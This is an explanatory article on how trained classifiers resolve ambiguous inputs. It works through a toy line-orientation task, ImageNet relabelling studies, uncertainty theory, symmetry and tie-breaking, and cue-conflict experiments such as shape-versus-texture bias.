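# How learned classifiers resolve ambiguous inputs, and why a consistent tie-breaking standard matters

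## What makes an input ambiguous

In machine learning, a classifier is a system that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, one label from a fixed list. A spam filter has two labels, and a program that reads handwritten digits has ten. Developers usually collect training data, meaning inputs that already have labels, and use a learning procedure to adjust the numbers inside the system until its answers match those labels, rather than writing the decision rule themselves.

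An input is ambiguous when the intended meaning of the labels allows more than one answer or does not settle any. For example, a photograph of a desk may fit several labels because it shows a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, while a line leaning halfway between vertical and horizontal fits neither label clearly. The classifier still returns a label, and a user who sees only that label cannot tell that another would have been equally good.

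A classifier gives every label a score and outputs the label with the highest one. In many neural networks the scores are positive and add up to one, so they look like probabilities. The decision boundary is the set of inputs on which the two highest scores are equal. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2022) defines it formally as the inputs x for which f_i(x) = f_j(x) = max_q f_q(x) for two different labels i and j, where f_i(x) is the score of label i. The boundary depends on the particular trained model, and training the same network again from a different random start will usually shift it. Ambiguity depends on what the labels mean, which retraining doesn't change, so a model can score one label far above the rest on an ambiguous input and can also produce a tie on a clear one.

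### A task with ten images

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, devised a task small enough to work through by hand. Each image is a square grid of pixels containing one straight line, either vertical or horizontal. At 5×5 pixels this gives ten images, one for each column and one for each row. Line pixels start at 1 and background pixels at 0. Every pixel then goes up by 0.02 in a vertical image and down by 0.02 in a horizontal one, a difference that is hardly visible. A vertical line thus has the value 1.02 on a background of 0.02, and a horizontal line has the value 0.98 on a background of −0.02.

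A cue is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data. In this task, the obvious cue is line orientation, but orientation and overall brightness both predict the label perfectly, because the pixels of a vertical image add up to 5.5 and those of a horizontal image to 4.5. Fawzi and colleagues give a rule that uses brightness alone: add up the 25 pixels, divide by 5 and subtract 1. The result is +0.1 for every vertical image and −0.1 for every horizontal one, so the rule makes no mistakes. Capturing orientation takes a more flexible rule, and they show for 2×2 images that one built from products of pairs of pixels is flexible enough. Both kinds of rule give the same answers on all ten training images.

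Four new images, adapted from this set-up, bring out what the training data left open.

| Image | Line | Background |
|---|---|---|
| A | vertical | −0.02 throughout, the shade that accompanied horizontal lines in training |
| B | a staircase zigzag of nine pixels, from the top left to the bottom right corner | 0 throughout |
| C | vertical, in the middle column | shading from −0.04 in the left column to +0.04 in the right column |
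| D | none | the same shading as in C |

The zigzag in image B looks like this:

```
1 1 0 0 0
0 1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1 0
0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 0 1
```

### Where ambiguity comes from

When a photograph is ambiguous, the usual reason is that it shows several things. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has been the standard test of image classifiers for more than a decade. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found that more than three quarters of the ImageNet pictures with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a computer keyboard and a desk, each of which has its own category. All four labels are true of such a picture, which is a problem only because the classifier must give a single one.

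An input can also be ambiguous because a label is vague, as "vertical" is. A line that leans by one degree is still vertical and a flat line is not, but no exact angle marks the change. The zigzag takes four steps across and four steps down, which puts it in the middle of the disputed range. One could also describe it as a picture with both horizontal and vertical lines, so a single image can be ambiguous for more than one reason. Some ImageNet categories, such as promontory and cliff, also have no exact boundary between them. Others are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which no photograph could separate.

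An input can also be ambiguous because it lacks the information needed to classify it. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of an ultrasound image that does not contain enough information to tell whether the patient has cancer. The patient either has cancer or does not, but even the best radiologist could give only a probability from the image. In the line task, covering everything except a single pixel of the line would similarly remove the information about its orientation, though the pixel's value of 1.02 or 0.98 would still show its brightness.

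Image A, the vertical line on the dark background, is complete and clear, but it contains a cue conflict, meaning that two cues that agreed throughout training now point to different labels. An old fable in machine learning has the same structure. A network learns to detect tanks from photographs, but all the tank pictures were taken on sunny days and all the others on cloudy ones, so the cues conflict when a tank appears under clouds. Whether such an input is ambiguous depends on what is known about the labels. Image A is simply vertical if the labels mean "vertical line" and "horizontal line", but if all anyone has is ten examples marked "class 1" and "class 2", both readings fit. Fawzi and colleagues regard orientation as the essence of the task, partly because people notice it and partly because disturbing it takes a much larger change to the image. That judgement is sensible, but it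 comes from people, since nothing in the ten labels favours orientation.

Whether Image C, the vertical line over a shaded background, is ambiguous also depends on the reading. It is easy to sort by orientation, but it falls exactly midway when sorted by brightness because its pixels add up to 5.

Image D contains no line, and the question of its orientation has no answer because nobody defined the categories for such inputs. This is very common in practice. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are reserved for testing, and their annotators repeatedly had to ask questions such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. Looking more closely at the photograph does not answer these questions. The team had to decide, and it added marks for toys and drawings and for reflections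 so that all annotators would treat these cases alike.

### Neighbouring problems

Several other problems with classifiers can be mistaken for ambiguity. The simplest is a wrong label. One ImageNet photograph is labelled "pier", but Volkov and colleagues found that it shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Correcting the label solves that problem. Another is difficulty. The same team found a photograph of a sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper, a species that looks nearly identical to anyone but an expert. They identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The photograph was not ambiguous, because it had one correct label even though many people would have got it wrong.

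An input is unfamiliar when the training data represent it poorly. Weiss and colleagues imagine an ultrasound image of a patient with an implant. A network trained on few images of implants may mistake the implant for a sign of disease, while a human expert labels the image without hesitation, and that label can then be used in the next round of training. Sending an image to an expert does not help if the expert cannot decide how to label it either.

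Their formal definition makes explicit that ambiguity does not depend on any model. An input x is truly ambiguous if and only if P(c | x), the probability that x belongs to class c, is above zero for more than one class. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word, since an image like D, to which no class applies, counts as invalid instead. But it also includes inputs with only a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to a second class.

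A classifier can be uncertain about an input that is not ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues ran a standard classifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and inspected the 300 images whose scores were most evenly spread across the possible digits. They judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous, and only a few of those were clear cases. Some of the other 282 were not proper digits, and others were ordinary digits on which the model had failed to settle. The selection depends on the researchers' own judgement. They expect ambiguous inputs to lie near the boundary of a well-trained classifier, but an input near the boundary is not necessarily ambiguous. The distinction also matters for safety. When the researchers tested 16 methods for flagging risky inputs, those best at catching ambiguous images did worse on invalid, unfamiliar and deliberately manipulated ones.

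An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate, minimal change to an input that switches the classifier's answer. Fawzi and colleagues can calculate this change exactly for the brightness rule in the line task. Lowering every pixel of a vertical image by 0.02 brings the rule's output from +0.1 to zero, and anything beyond that flips the label. Image A goes twice as far in the same direction, so it is what an attacker would produce. It can be both adversarial and ambiguous, because "adversarial" describes an input's effect on a particular model, while "ambiguous" describes its relation to the meaning of the labels. If the labels clearly mean orientation, image A is an attack on the brightness rule but is not ambiguous. *Doppelgangers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) studies inputs that people can barely tell apart but that receive different labels, and shows that for some tasks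 no classifier can be robust against them, because the classes themselves are ambiguous.

### Whether more data would help

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from inherent randomness and remains however much data one collects. Weiss and colleagues place unfamiliar inputs under epistemic uncertainty and ambiguous ones under aleatoric uncertainty, but the vertical line on a dark background is a counterexample to this scheme.

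Suppose that the labels mean either orientation or brightness, and that both meanings are equally likely at the outset. Every training image fits both meanings equally well, so the odds are still even after ten images or ten million. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is mutual information, which here is how much one would learn about the label of image A by learning the true meaning. It equals one bit. A person who knew the meaning would have no doubt about the label, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic. More training images of the same sort would not reduce it, but one labelled copy of image A would remove it.

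Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves the general point with a construction of the same shape. All training inputs come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. A hidden bit fixes the labels in a second region, from which no training data come. The mutual information about a label in the second region stays at one bit for any size of training set, and a single observation there brings it to zero. It follows that the field's usual measure of epistemic uncertainty and its usual definition, "the part that more training data would remove", cannot both be right. Young ties reducibility to a pair, the uncertainty together with the kind of data one is able to collect, and arrives at three categories in place of two:

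- uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the hidden fact;
- uncertainty that shrinks with more data of the same sort;
- uncertainty that shrinks only with data from a different source, as with image A.

The proof also shows that when exceptions from the neglected region make up a fraction η of the training data, the number of examples needed grows as 1/η. In the line task, if one image in every thousand had a mismatched background, a learner would need about a thousand images to begin telling the two meanings apart.

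Others had already criticized the division on less formal grounds. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that even a coin toss, the textbook case of chance, counts as chance only within a given model of the situation, since someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than by guessing. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* makes a similar point about chatbots. The doubt left by an unclear request is irreducible if the chatbot must answer at once, but becomes reducible if it may ask a question back. The post also reports that, across twelve methods meant to estimate the two kinds separately, the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which suggests that they mostly measured the same thing. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024),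 in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, start instead from the decision at stake. They define uncertainty as the loss expected from the best available action, and then ask how much new data would lower it. On that view, the uncertainty in choosing between "sunglass" and "sunglasses" may be close to zero, while an equally even doubt about a tumour is large.

The zigzag and the empty shaded image need a different solution. If a hundred people labeled the zigzag, their answers might split in a stable way, but no further fact about the image would show which group was right. Whoever set the task could end the doubt by choosing a label, but that would be a decision about how to use the word. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological" for uncertainty about whether the categories themselves are adequate, and distinguishes it from the two familiar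 kinds. If the only labels are "vertical" and "horizontal", an image without a line is a reason to change the list or add a rule.

### How common it is

ImageNet is the best-studied case, and the way it was labeled explains much of its ambiguity. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2020), its makers searched the internet for the name of each category, so every picture had a proposed label before any person looked at it. Paid workers then saw a grid of pictures with one category and selected those that contained it, with instructions to ignore other objects, so no one ever chose among labels.

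Tsipras and colleagues asked new annotators two questions about 10,000 of the validation images. The first repeated the original question: does this image contain an object of this category? For nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted another label at least as often as the official one, and they sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for a picture of a single object. The second question showed a short list of candidate labels and asked for one label per object, plus the main object, which sharply reduced confusion. Even so, 2,156 images, more than a fifth, contained objects from several categories, and in 650 of these most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the official label. Telling annotators to label the main object therefore resolves less ambiguity than it might seem to.

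Beyer and colleagues used models to propose labels and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. Five raters reviewed each of the other 24,889 images. They saw up to eight candidate labels at a time and answered yes or no if they were 95% sure, and maybe otherwise. About 29% of the relabelled images had several objects or a category with synonyms. In the two 2026 studies from a group in Prague, trained annotators worked with model predictions on screen and discussed hard cases together. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to label every object from any ImageNet category. The study covered 625 categories and excluded most of the wildlife that is hard to tell apart. Volkov and colleagues covered all 1,000 categories. They also began by asking for every object, but found that the answer depended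 on how hard each annotator looked for things a few dozen pixels wide, so they changed the instruction to ask for objects that stand out at first viewing.

| Study | Images covered | Several valid labels | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% | not counted |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| Kisel and colleagues | 31,250 | 37.9% | 4.3% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% | 3.8% |

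Volkov and colleagues calculate their 14.9% over the whole validation set, although only about half of the images went to raters, and this explains most of the difference from 29%. The rest of the spread in the table reflects the instructions. People who are told to look for everything find more, and seeing model predictions on the screen helps them, though it may also nudge them towards labels they would not have thought of. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) cites another estimate, 30.0%, from a random sample of 1,000 images. There is no single true rate. The evidence supports a range from about one image in seven to more than one in three, and the more thorough recent work is at the upper end.

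The validation set also contains wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues put them at about 12% of the set, but this figure matches their image counts only if it includes the 3.8% of pictures with no valid label.

These percentages mostly count pictures with several objects, along with duplicate categories. They are little help in estimating how often a classifier meets a vague borderline case or conflicting cues, for which nobody has a comparable count. ImageNet is not an extreme example, either. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* describes a 2025 relabelling of 25,200 test photographs from a collection that sorts pictures into 504 activities. Each photograph originally had one label, and after the relabelling the average was 4.74.

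A classifier trained on single labels learns which of several valid labels the data collection process tended to favour, rather than picking among them at random. Beyer and colleagues calculated that, for desktop computers, a system choosing randomly among the valid labels would match ImageNet's official label 29.9% of the time. Two strong networks of the time matched it 71.1% of the time, which they could do only by learning that preference from the training data.

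## Why every classifier must face ties

More training moves a classifier's decision boundary but cannot remove it. If the classifier uses at least two labels and its scores change gradually as the image changes, some possible image produces a tie.

### Blending one line into another

The training image V has a vertical line in the middle column, and the training image H has a horizontal line in the middle row. The blend (1 − t)V + tH changes gradually from V to H as t goes from 0 to 1. We define s as the "vertical" score minus the "horizontal" score. If a classifier labels both images correctly, s is positive for V and negative for H. If s is also continuous, meaning that it never jumps as the image changes smoothly, it must be zero for some blend in between, and the two scores for that image are tied.

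For the brightness rule, s falls steadily from +0.1 to −0.1 and reaches zero exactly halfway. The tied image is a plus sign, with arms at 0.5, a centre at 1 and a background at 0. Another classifier may tie earlier or later on the path. With ten labels, some other label may score highest for part of the path, but two labels must tie for the highest score whenever the top label changes.

The argument assumes that the scores are continuous and that the blended images count as possible inputs. Standard neural networks meet the first condition because they consist of additions, multiplications and other operations without jumps. The main objection is to the second condition, because digital images have a limited number of brightness levels. The blend therefore moves in small steps, and the score can skip over zero. There may then be no exact tie, but two neighbouring images on the path still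 receive different labels.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) proves a stronger result for digital images. For any classifier of n-by-n greyscale images, and any class containing at most half of all possible images, changing about 1.5n of the n² pixels is enough to change the label of more than 97% of the images in that class. For an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, that is about 1,500 pixels in a million. This happens because nearly all of a region in a space with very many dimensions lies close to its edge. But most possible images look like static, so the theorem does not show that a typical photograph is that close to a boundary. It is also of little use for 5×5 images, where the bound is nine changed pixels out of 25.

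To show that their bound is nearly the best possible, Dai and Gifford use a classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. The brightness rule does the same. It is fragile in the line task only because the two kinds of training image differ so little in brightness.

At an exact tie, the scores give no ground for choosing. Lei and colleagues draw one of the tied labels at random.

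### An image that is its own reflection

Reflecting an image in the anti-diagonal, the line from the bottom left corner to the top right, turns vertical lines into horizontal ones and leaves the zigzag, image B, unchanged. Suppose that s always changes sign under this reflection R, so that s(Rx) = −s(x). Because RB is the same image as B, s(B) = −s(B), so s(B) must be zero.

This is a small case of a general fact about equivariant networks. A function f is equivariant if f(gx) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in some chosen set, so transforming the input transforms the output to match. For example, if a network predicts the forces on the atoms of a molecule, rotating the molecule should rotate the forces. In the line task, reflecting the image should swap the two scores. Engineers build such symmetries into networks so that the networks do not have to learn every orientation separately.

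Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, describe a limitation of equivariant networks, which satisfy f(gx) = g·f(x). If a transformation g leaves the input unchanged, so that gx = x, then f(x) = g·f(x), so the output has every symmetry of the input. This is known as Curie's principle, after the physicist Pierre Curie, who stated an early version in 1894. Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking*, give an example from chemistry. An equivariant network cannot turn benzene, a ring with sixfold rotational symmetry, into dichlorobenzene, which has two chlorine atoms and lacks that symmetry, because nothing in the ring marks where the chlorine should go.

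Most classifiers are not equivariant, and an ordinary network will usually give the zigzag a clear label. If the brightness difference is removed, so that all ten lines have the value 1 on a background of 0, the training images cannot be the reason for that choice. For any score s that sorts the training images correctly, the mirror-image score −s(Rx) sorts them correctly too, and it gives the opposite answer on the zigzag. The choice must come from something that does not share the task's symmetry, such as the random numbers used to start training or a built-in preference of the network's design. Restoring the brightness difference breaks the symmetry of the data, and the argument does not apply to the brightness rule because reflection does not change the sum of the pixels.

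Built-in symmetry can also create ties that the task does not require. *Relaxing Equivariance Constraints with Non-stationary Continuous Filters* (2022) reports a test on handwritten sixes, half of which the researchers had turned upside down. A network whose output is unaffected by rotation scored 50% at telling the two kinds apart, no better than chance, while a network with a relaxed constraint scored 100%. Lin, Cen and colleagues (2026) show in *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* that the output can have more symmetry than the input even when the constraint suits the task, and they give a way to calculate the smallest possible excess. For five points spaced evenly around a circle, for example, features built from wave patterns of degree 4 on a sphere lose information about how far the figure has turned about its axis, those of degree 3 lose all information about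 its orientation, and those of degree 5 can preserve its orientation. Better features remove the excess symmetry, but the output still has at least as much symmetry as the input, so the zigzag stays tied.

Breaking that tie requires extra information. The simplest source is noise added to the image, but Kaba and Ravanbakhsh point out that a continuous network needs a lot of noise, because nearly symmetric images still get nearly equal scores. Lawrence and colleagues instead give the network an extra random input and require only the probabilities to be symmetric. Each draw then labels the zigzag either "vertical" or "horizontal", with equal probability. Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, feed in an additional object that singles out one of the equally valid outputs, and *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses a reference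 orientation for the same purpose.

A rule that computes a standard orientation from the image alone does not help. *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance* (2023) explains that such a rule is ill-defined for symmetric inputs, because several transformations fit equally well. The rule can also make the network discontinuous, as *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) discusses.

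Kaba and Ravanbakhsh propose a weaker requirement called "relaxed equivariance". The output must still change with the input, but for a symmetric input any of the equivalent outputs is acceptable. They derive this condition from the ordinary practice of returning the most probable answer. When several answers tie for the highest probability, a "choice function" has to select one, and the task's symmetry does not determine which function to use.

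### Deciding within a time limit

In the old puzzle of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport generalized the puzzle in *Buridan's Principle* (2012), which he first wrote in 1984. He argues that if the input varies continuously and the decision is discrete, no time limit is long enough to guarantee a decision.

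The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and A_t(x) is the position after t seconds of a donkey that started at x. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. If A_t(x) is continuous in x, it takes every value in between, so a range of starting positions leaves the donkey between the bales at time t. This holds for every t, including times long enough for the donkey to starve.

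Lamport assumes that the later state of a physical system depends continuously on its initial state. He acknowledges that no experiment of finite precision can confirm this, but physicists generally require it of a theory. In practice, the assumption predicts that a decision will occasionally take far longer than usual. Engineers can provoke such delays with a test circuit that searches for the point of indecision. This can hold up a device that normally decides within a microsecond for milliseconds.

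A rule for doubtful cases, such as the often suggested "stop if you cannot decide", does not solve the donkey's problem, because deciding whether it is in doubt is another discrete decision on a continuous input. Random vibration does not help either, because it can knock a balanced ball off a knife edge but is just as likely to keep a falling ball up. Fixing the answer in advance does work, because it removes the decision, but a driver who always waits at a railway crossing would wait even if the next train were an hour away.

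Computer designers encountered this problem in circuits that check whether another device has sent a signal. If 0 volts stands for zero and 5 volts for one, an undecided circuit might output 2.5 volts, which some parts of the machine read as zero and others as one. Lamport thinks this probably caused some early systems to fail once or twice a week. The remedy is to wait a little longer, because the probability that a well-designed circuit is still undecided falls exponentially with time.

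Lamport's principle mostly does not apply to a program that classifies a stored image. Computer memory keeps the voltages for zero and one well apart, so the program's input is not continuous, and the program can compare two scores in a fixed number of steps even if they are equal. The principle is therefore a poor reason to expect a classifier to freeze. But the input is continuous at the camera, which has to convert an amount of light into one brightness level or the next, so borderline cases still arise before the image is stored. Lamport names video input as a case where the problem returns.

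### Labels that no visible border separates

The arguments from continuity and time depend on continuous quantities, but Kamberov assumes only that people cannot see very small differences. Two inputs are indiscriminable for a person at a given time if the person cannot obtain or use the knowledge that they are distinct at that time. Each input is then called a Doppelgänger of the other. A classifier is "regular" if it never gives different labels to such a pair. A classification problem with m labels is "well defined" if some regular classifier uses all m labels.

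Indiscriminability does not always carry over from one pair to the next. A person may be unable to tell the first grey from the second, or the second from the third, and still see that the first and third differ. Kamberov therefore puts two inputs in the same group if a chain of indiscriminable pairs connects them. If a classifier gives the two ends of a chain different labels, it must give different labels to some indiscriminable pair along the chain. A regular classifier must therefore give each group a single label, and if there are more labels than groups, some label goes unused. Kamberov's criterion is that a problem with m labels is well defined exactly when there are at least m groups.

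Suppose people notice a difference in brightness only when it reaches 2%. Then 36 steps, each too small to notice, lead from one grey to another that is twice as bright. Such steps connect all the greys into one group, so every classifier that sorts them into "dark" and "light" separates some pair that looks identical. The line task is well defined if its ten images are the only possible inputs, since they all look different. If the gradual blends between them are also inputs, a chain connects V to H and the task is no longer well defined. A third label for unclear cases would not help, because the chain would then have to cross from "vertical" to "unclear" between two images that look identical. Kamberov similarly warns that adding a label for unfamiliar data can split a group that was previously whole.

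Kamberov's conclusion that such classes are themselves ambiguous follows only if the labels describe something people judge by eye. If "light" means "above 100 units on a light meter", the border is exact even though nobody can see it, and a classifier that separates two identical-looking greys may label both correctly.

### Whether exact ties matter

Exact ties matter despite the objection that they have probability zero, as does drawing exactly 0 at random from a continuous range. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh prove a result of this kind, that for any finite set of symmetries, the symmetric inputs take up no volume in the space of all inputs. But they also give reasons why such inputs matter. Some data, such as networks of nodes and links, are discrete. Symmetric objects may be unusually common in the data, which often happens in physics. And many neural networks set negative internal values to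 zero, which can make their intermediate results symmetric when the input was not. Discreteness alone makes a large difference in the line task, since one in 1,024 of all 5×5 images in pure black and white is its own reflection in the anti-diagonal.

Near ties do take up volume. Suppose a camera records 256 levels between 0 and 1. A barely visible shift of one level in all 25 pixels changes the brightness rule's output by about 0.02, so it can reverse the label of any image with an output between −0.02 and +0.02. That band covers a fifth of the distance between the two kinds of training image. Equivariant networks have a similar band around symmetric images. If a network's output changes by at most k times the change in its input, then raising one pixel of the zigzag by 0.01 can separate the two scores by at most 0.01k. Kamberov's criterion also gives a band. If people miss differences below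 2%, then every grey within about 2% of a threshold between "dark" and "light" looks identical to some grey with the other label.

A band with positive volume may still contain few of the inputs that a classifier receives in use, and we can only find out how many from data. But someone may look for borderline inputs on purpose, and inside the band even small differences in rounding can change the label.

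The objection also concerns only the scores, and ambiguity does not depend on them. The brightness rule gives two ambiguous images scores that are far from a tie. The zigzag gets +0.8, eight times as high as any real vertical line, and image D, which contains no line, gets −1, ten times as far from zero as any real horizontal line.

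## How trained models settle ambiguous inputs without being told

An implicit resolution is the answer a trained model gives to an ambiguous input when nobody has specified one. It is a by-product of the rule the model learned from clear inputs. For example, the brightness rule labels the zigzag "vertical".

### Two rules that fit the same ten images

The brightness rule is

f = (sum of all pixels) / 5 − 1

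A second rule measures orientation. It adds up the pixels in each column and in each row, squares these totals and takes the difference:

q = (sum of the squared column totals) − (sum of the squared row totals)

For both rules, a positive result means "vertical" and a negative one "horizontal". Squaring makes q respond to orientation. A vertical line puts all its brightness into one column total but spreads it over five row totals, so the squared column totals add up to 5² = 25 and the squared row totals to 5 × 1² = 5.

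In a vertical training image, the column with the line adds up to 5 × 1.02 = 5.1, each other column to 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, and every row to 1.02 + 4 × 0.02 = 1.1. The squared column totals add up to 5.1² + 4 × 0.1² = 26.05 and the squared row totals to 5 × 1.1² = 6.05, so q = 26.05 − 6.05 = 20. In a horizontal image, every column adds up to 0.9, the row with the line to 4.9, and each other row to −0.1, so q = 4.05 − 24.05 = −20. The orientation rule therefore classifies every training image correctly, as does the brightness rule, which gives ±0.1.

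The four new images give these results:

| Image | Sum of pixels | f | Squared column totals | Squared row totals | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, vertical line on the dark background | 4.5 | −0.1 | 24.05 | 4.05 | 20 |
| B, zigzag | 9 | 0.8 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| C, vertical line over shading | 5 | 0 | 25.1 | 5 | 20.1 |
| D, shading alone | 0 | −1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

In image A, the line pixels are 0.98 and the background is −0.02. The zigzag has one column that totals 1 and four that total 2, and its rows have the same totals, so q is zero. In image C, the column totals are −0.2, −0.1, 5, 0.1 and 0.2, while every row totals 1. Image D has the same columns without the line, and its rows add up to zero.

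The two rules agree on all ten training images but disagree on all four new ones. The brightness rule labels the zigzag vertical only because it has nine bright pixels, while a straight line has five. Nine bright pixels scattered at random would get the same score. Anyone who read the size of f as confidence would trust this rule most on images B and D, where it makes the least sense. The orientation rule does better, but it still labels image D vertical, though by a margin 200 times smaller than for a real line, because the left-to-right shading makes the columns differ and the rows alike. Shading from top to bottom would reverse the label.

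Many more rules sort the ten training images perfectly. One is 200f + q, which gives +40 for the vertical images and −40 for the horizontal ones, and ties on image A. Rules with a weight below 200 on f classify image A as vertical, and those with a weight above 200 classify it as horizontal.

### Which cue a model learns

Some models can learn only one of the cues. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Fawzi and colleagues note that no linear classifier can separate the two kinds of line once the brightness difference is gone. Adding the five vertical images together pixel by pixel gives a uniform square, because every pixel belongs to exactly one vertical line. The five horizontal images add up to the same square. Any weighted sum therefore has the same total over both groups, so it cannot be above the threshold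 for every image in one group and below it for every image in the other.

The same argument shows that a linear model's design resolves the cue conflict in images like A before training begins. The five vertical lines on the dark background add up to the same square as the five horizontal training images, so a linear model that classifies the training images correctly must label at least one of those vertical lines horizontal.

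A more flexible network could learn either cue or a mixture. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested which it learns, using images of coloured, textured shapes in which two of the three properties predicted the label perfectly. After training, they fitted a linear readout to the network's internal activity to measure how well each property could be recovered. Colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape easier than texture, in both network designs they tried. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights. In some cases, training made the less recoverable cue even harder to recover, although it predicted every label.

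That experiment measures what information a network holds, which may not be what its answers depend on, so a second experiment tested the answers directly. The inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. One half of each string carried an easy cue, which a weighted sum can extract, and the other half carried a hard cue, which depends on how digits combine. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied the reliability of the easy one. Even when the easy cue was right only 80% of the time, the networks relied on it more than on the hard one. A cue's reliability matters, but a network may rely more on a less reliable cue if it is easier to learn.

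These were small artificial tasks with five training runs per condition, and they don't show which cue a model would use in the line task. Brightness resembles the easy cue because a weighted sum captures it, and orientation resembles the hard one because it needs products of pixels. But the brightness cue is very faint, at 0.02 per pixel, while turning a line changes eight pixels by a full unit. The simpler cue therefore has the weaker signal, and the experiment with digits can't show which property matters more because it varied only the reliability of the cues.

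### The same training with a different random seed

Even with the same network design and the same kind of data, the outcome can depend on the seed, the value that determines the random numbers at the start of training. To measure this effect, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million runs. Agents are programs that learn by trial and error which moves earn a reward. These learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Instead of a yellow line, the test mazes contained two objects that each resembled it in one respect, such as a red line and a yellow gem.

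Earlier researchers had found that agents reliably chose the yellow gem over the red line, which suggested that they had learned the colour and ignored the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek obtained the same result for most of 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went for the line, while others still chose the gem. Most reached their choice efficiently. A trained agent took about four steps on average, compared with 96 for one that moved at random.

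The way computers store colour explains this result. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and yellow is red and green together. During training, an agent could detect the yellow line equally well through the red values, the green values or both. An agent that uses only the green values cannot detect a red line on a black background, so it heads for the yellow gem. To test this, the researchers trained 100 more agents in mazes with black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, and those that chose the green line also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, which suggests that the apparent choice between colour and shape was largely an arbitrary choice between the red and green values.

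The other 44% remains unexplained, and some agents behaved in ways that were almost unique. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving efficiently. Training only ten agents would probably not have produced such a case. The seed determined both the starting weights and the training mazes, so their effects cannot be separated. The authors also caution that their small mazes with pure colours may be too simple for an agent to learn anything general about shape.

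### Shape against texture in photographs

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues reported the most influential experiment on cue conflict in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used photographs to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters and were then the standard design for image classification. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, labelled that cat "Indian elephant" with a score of 63.9%.

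The team combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 images of textures to make 1,280 mixed images in 16 categories. All four networks under test had classified the original images correctly. People saw each mixed image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The team told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and the other three networks between 17.2% and 42.9%.

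This preference for texture depends partly on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. Small details are enough to do well on ordinary ImageNet. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects, had the official label among its top five guesses for 70% of the pictures.

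Geirhos and colleagues noted that both people and networks found many of the mixed images hard to recognise, and later work has found serious problems with them. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 88 people identify the shapes and the textures separately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. Standard networks choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The published percentages don't show this, because a model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

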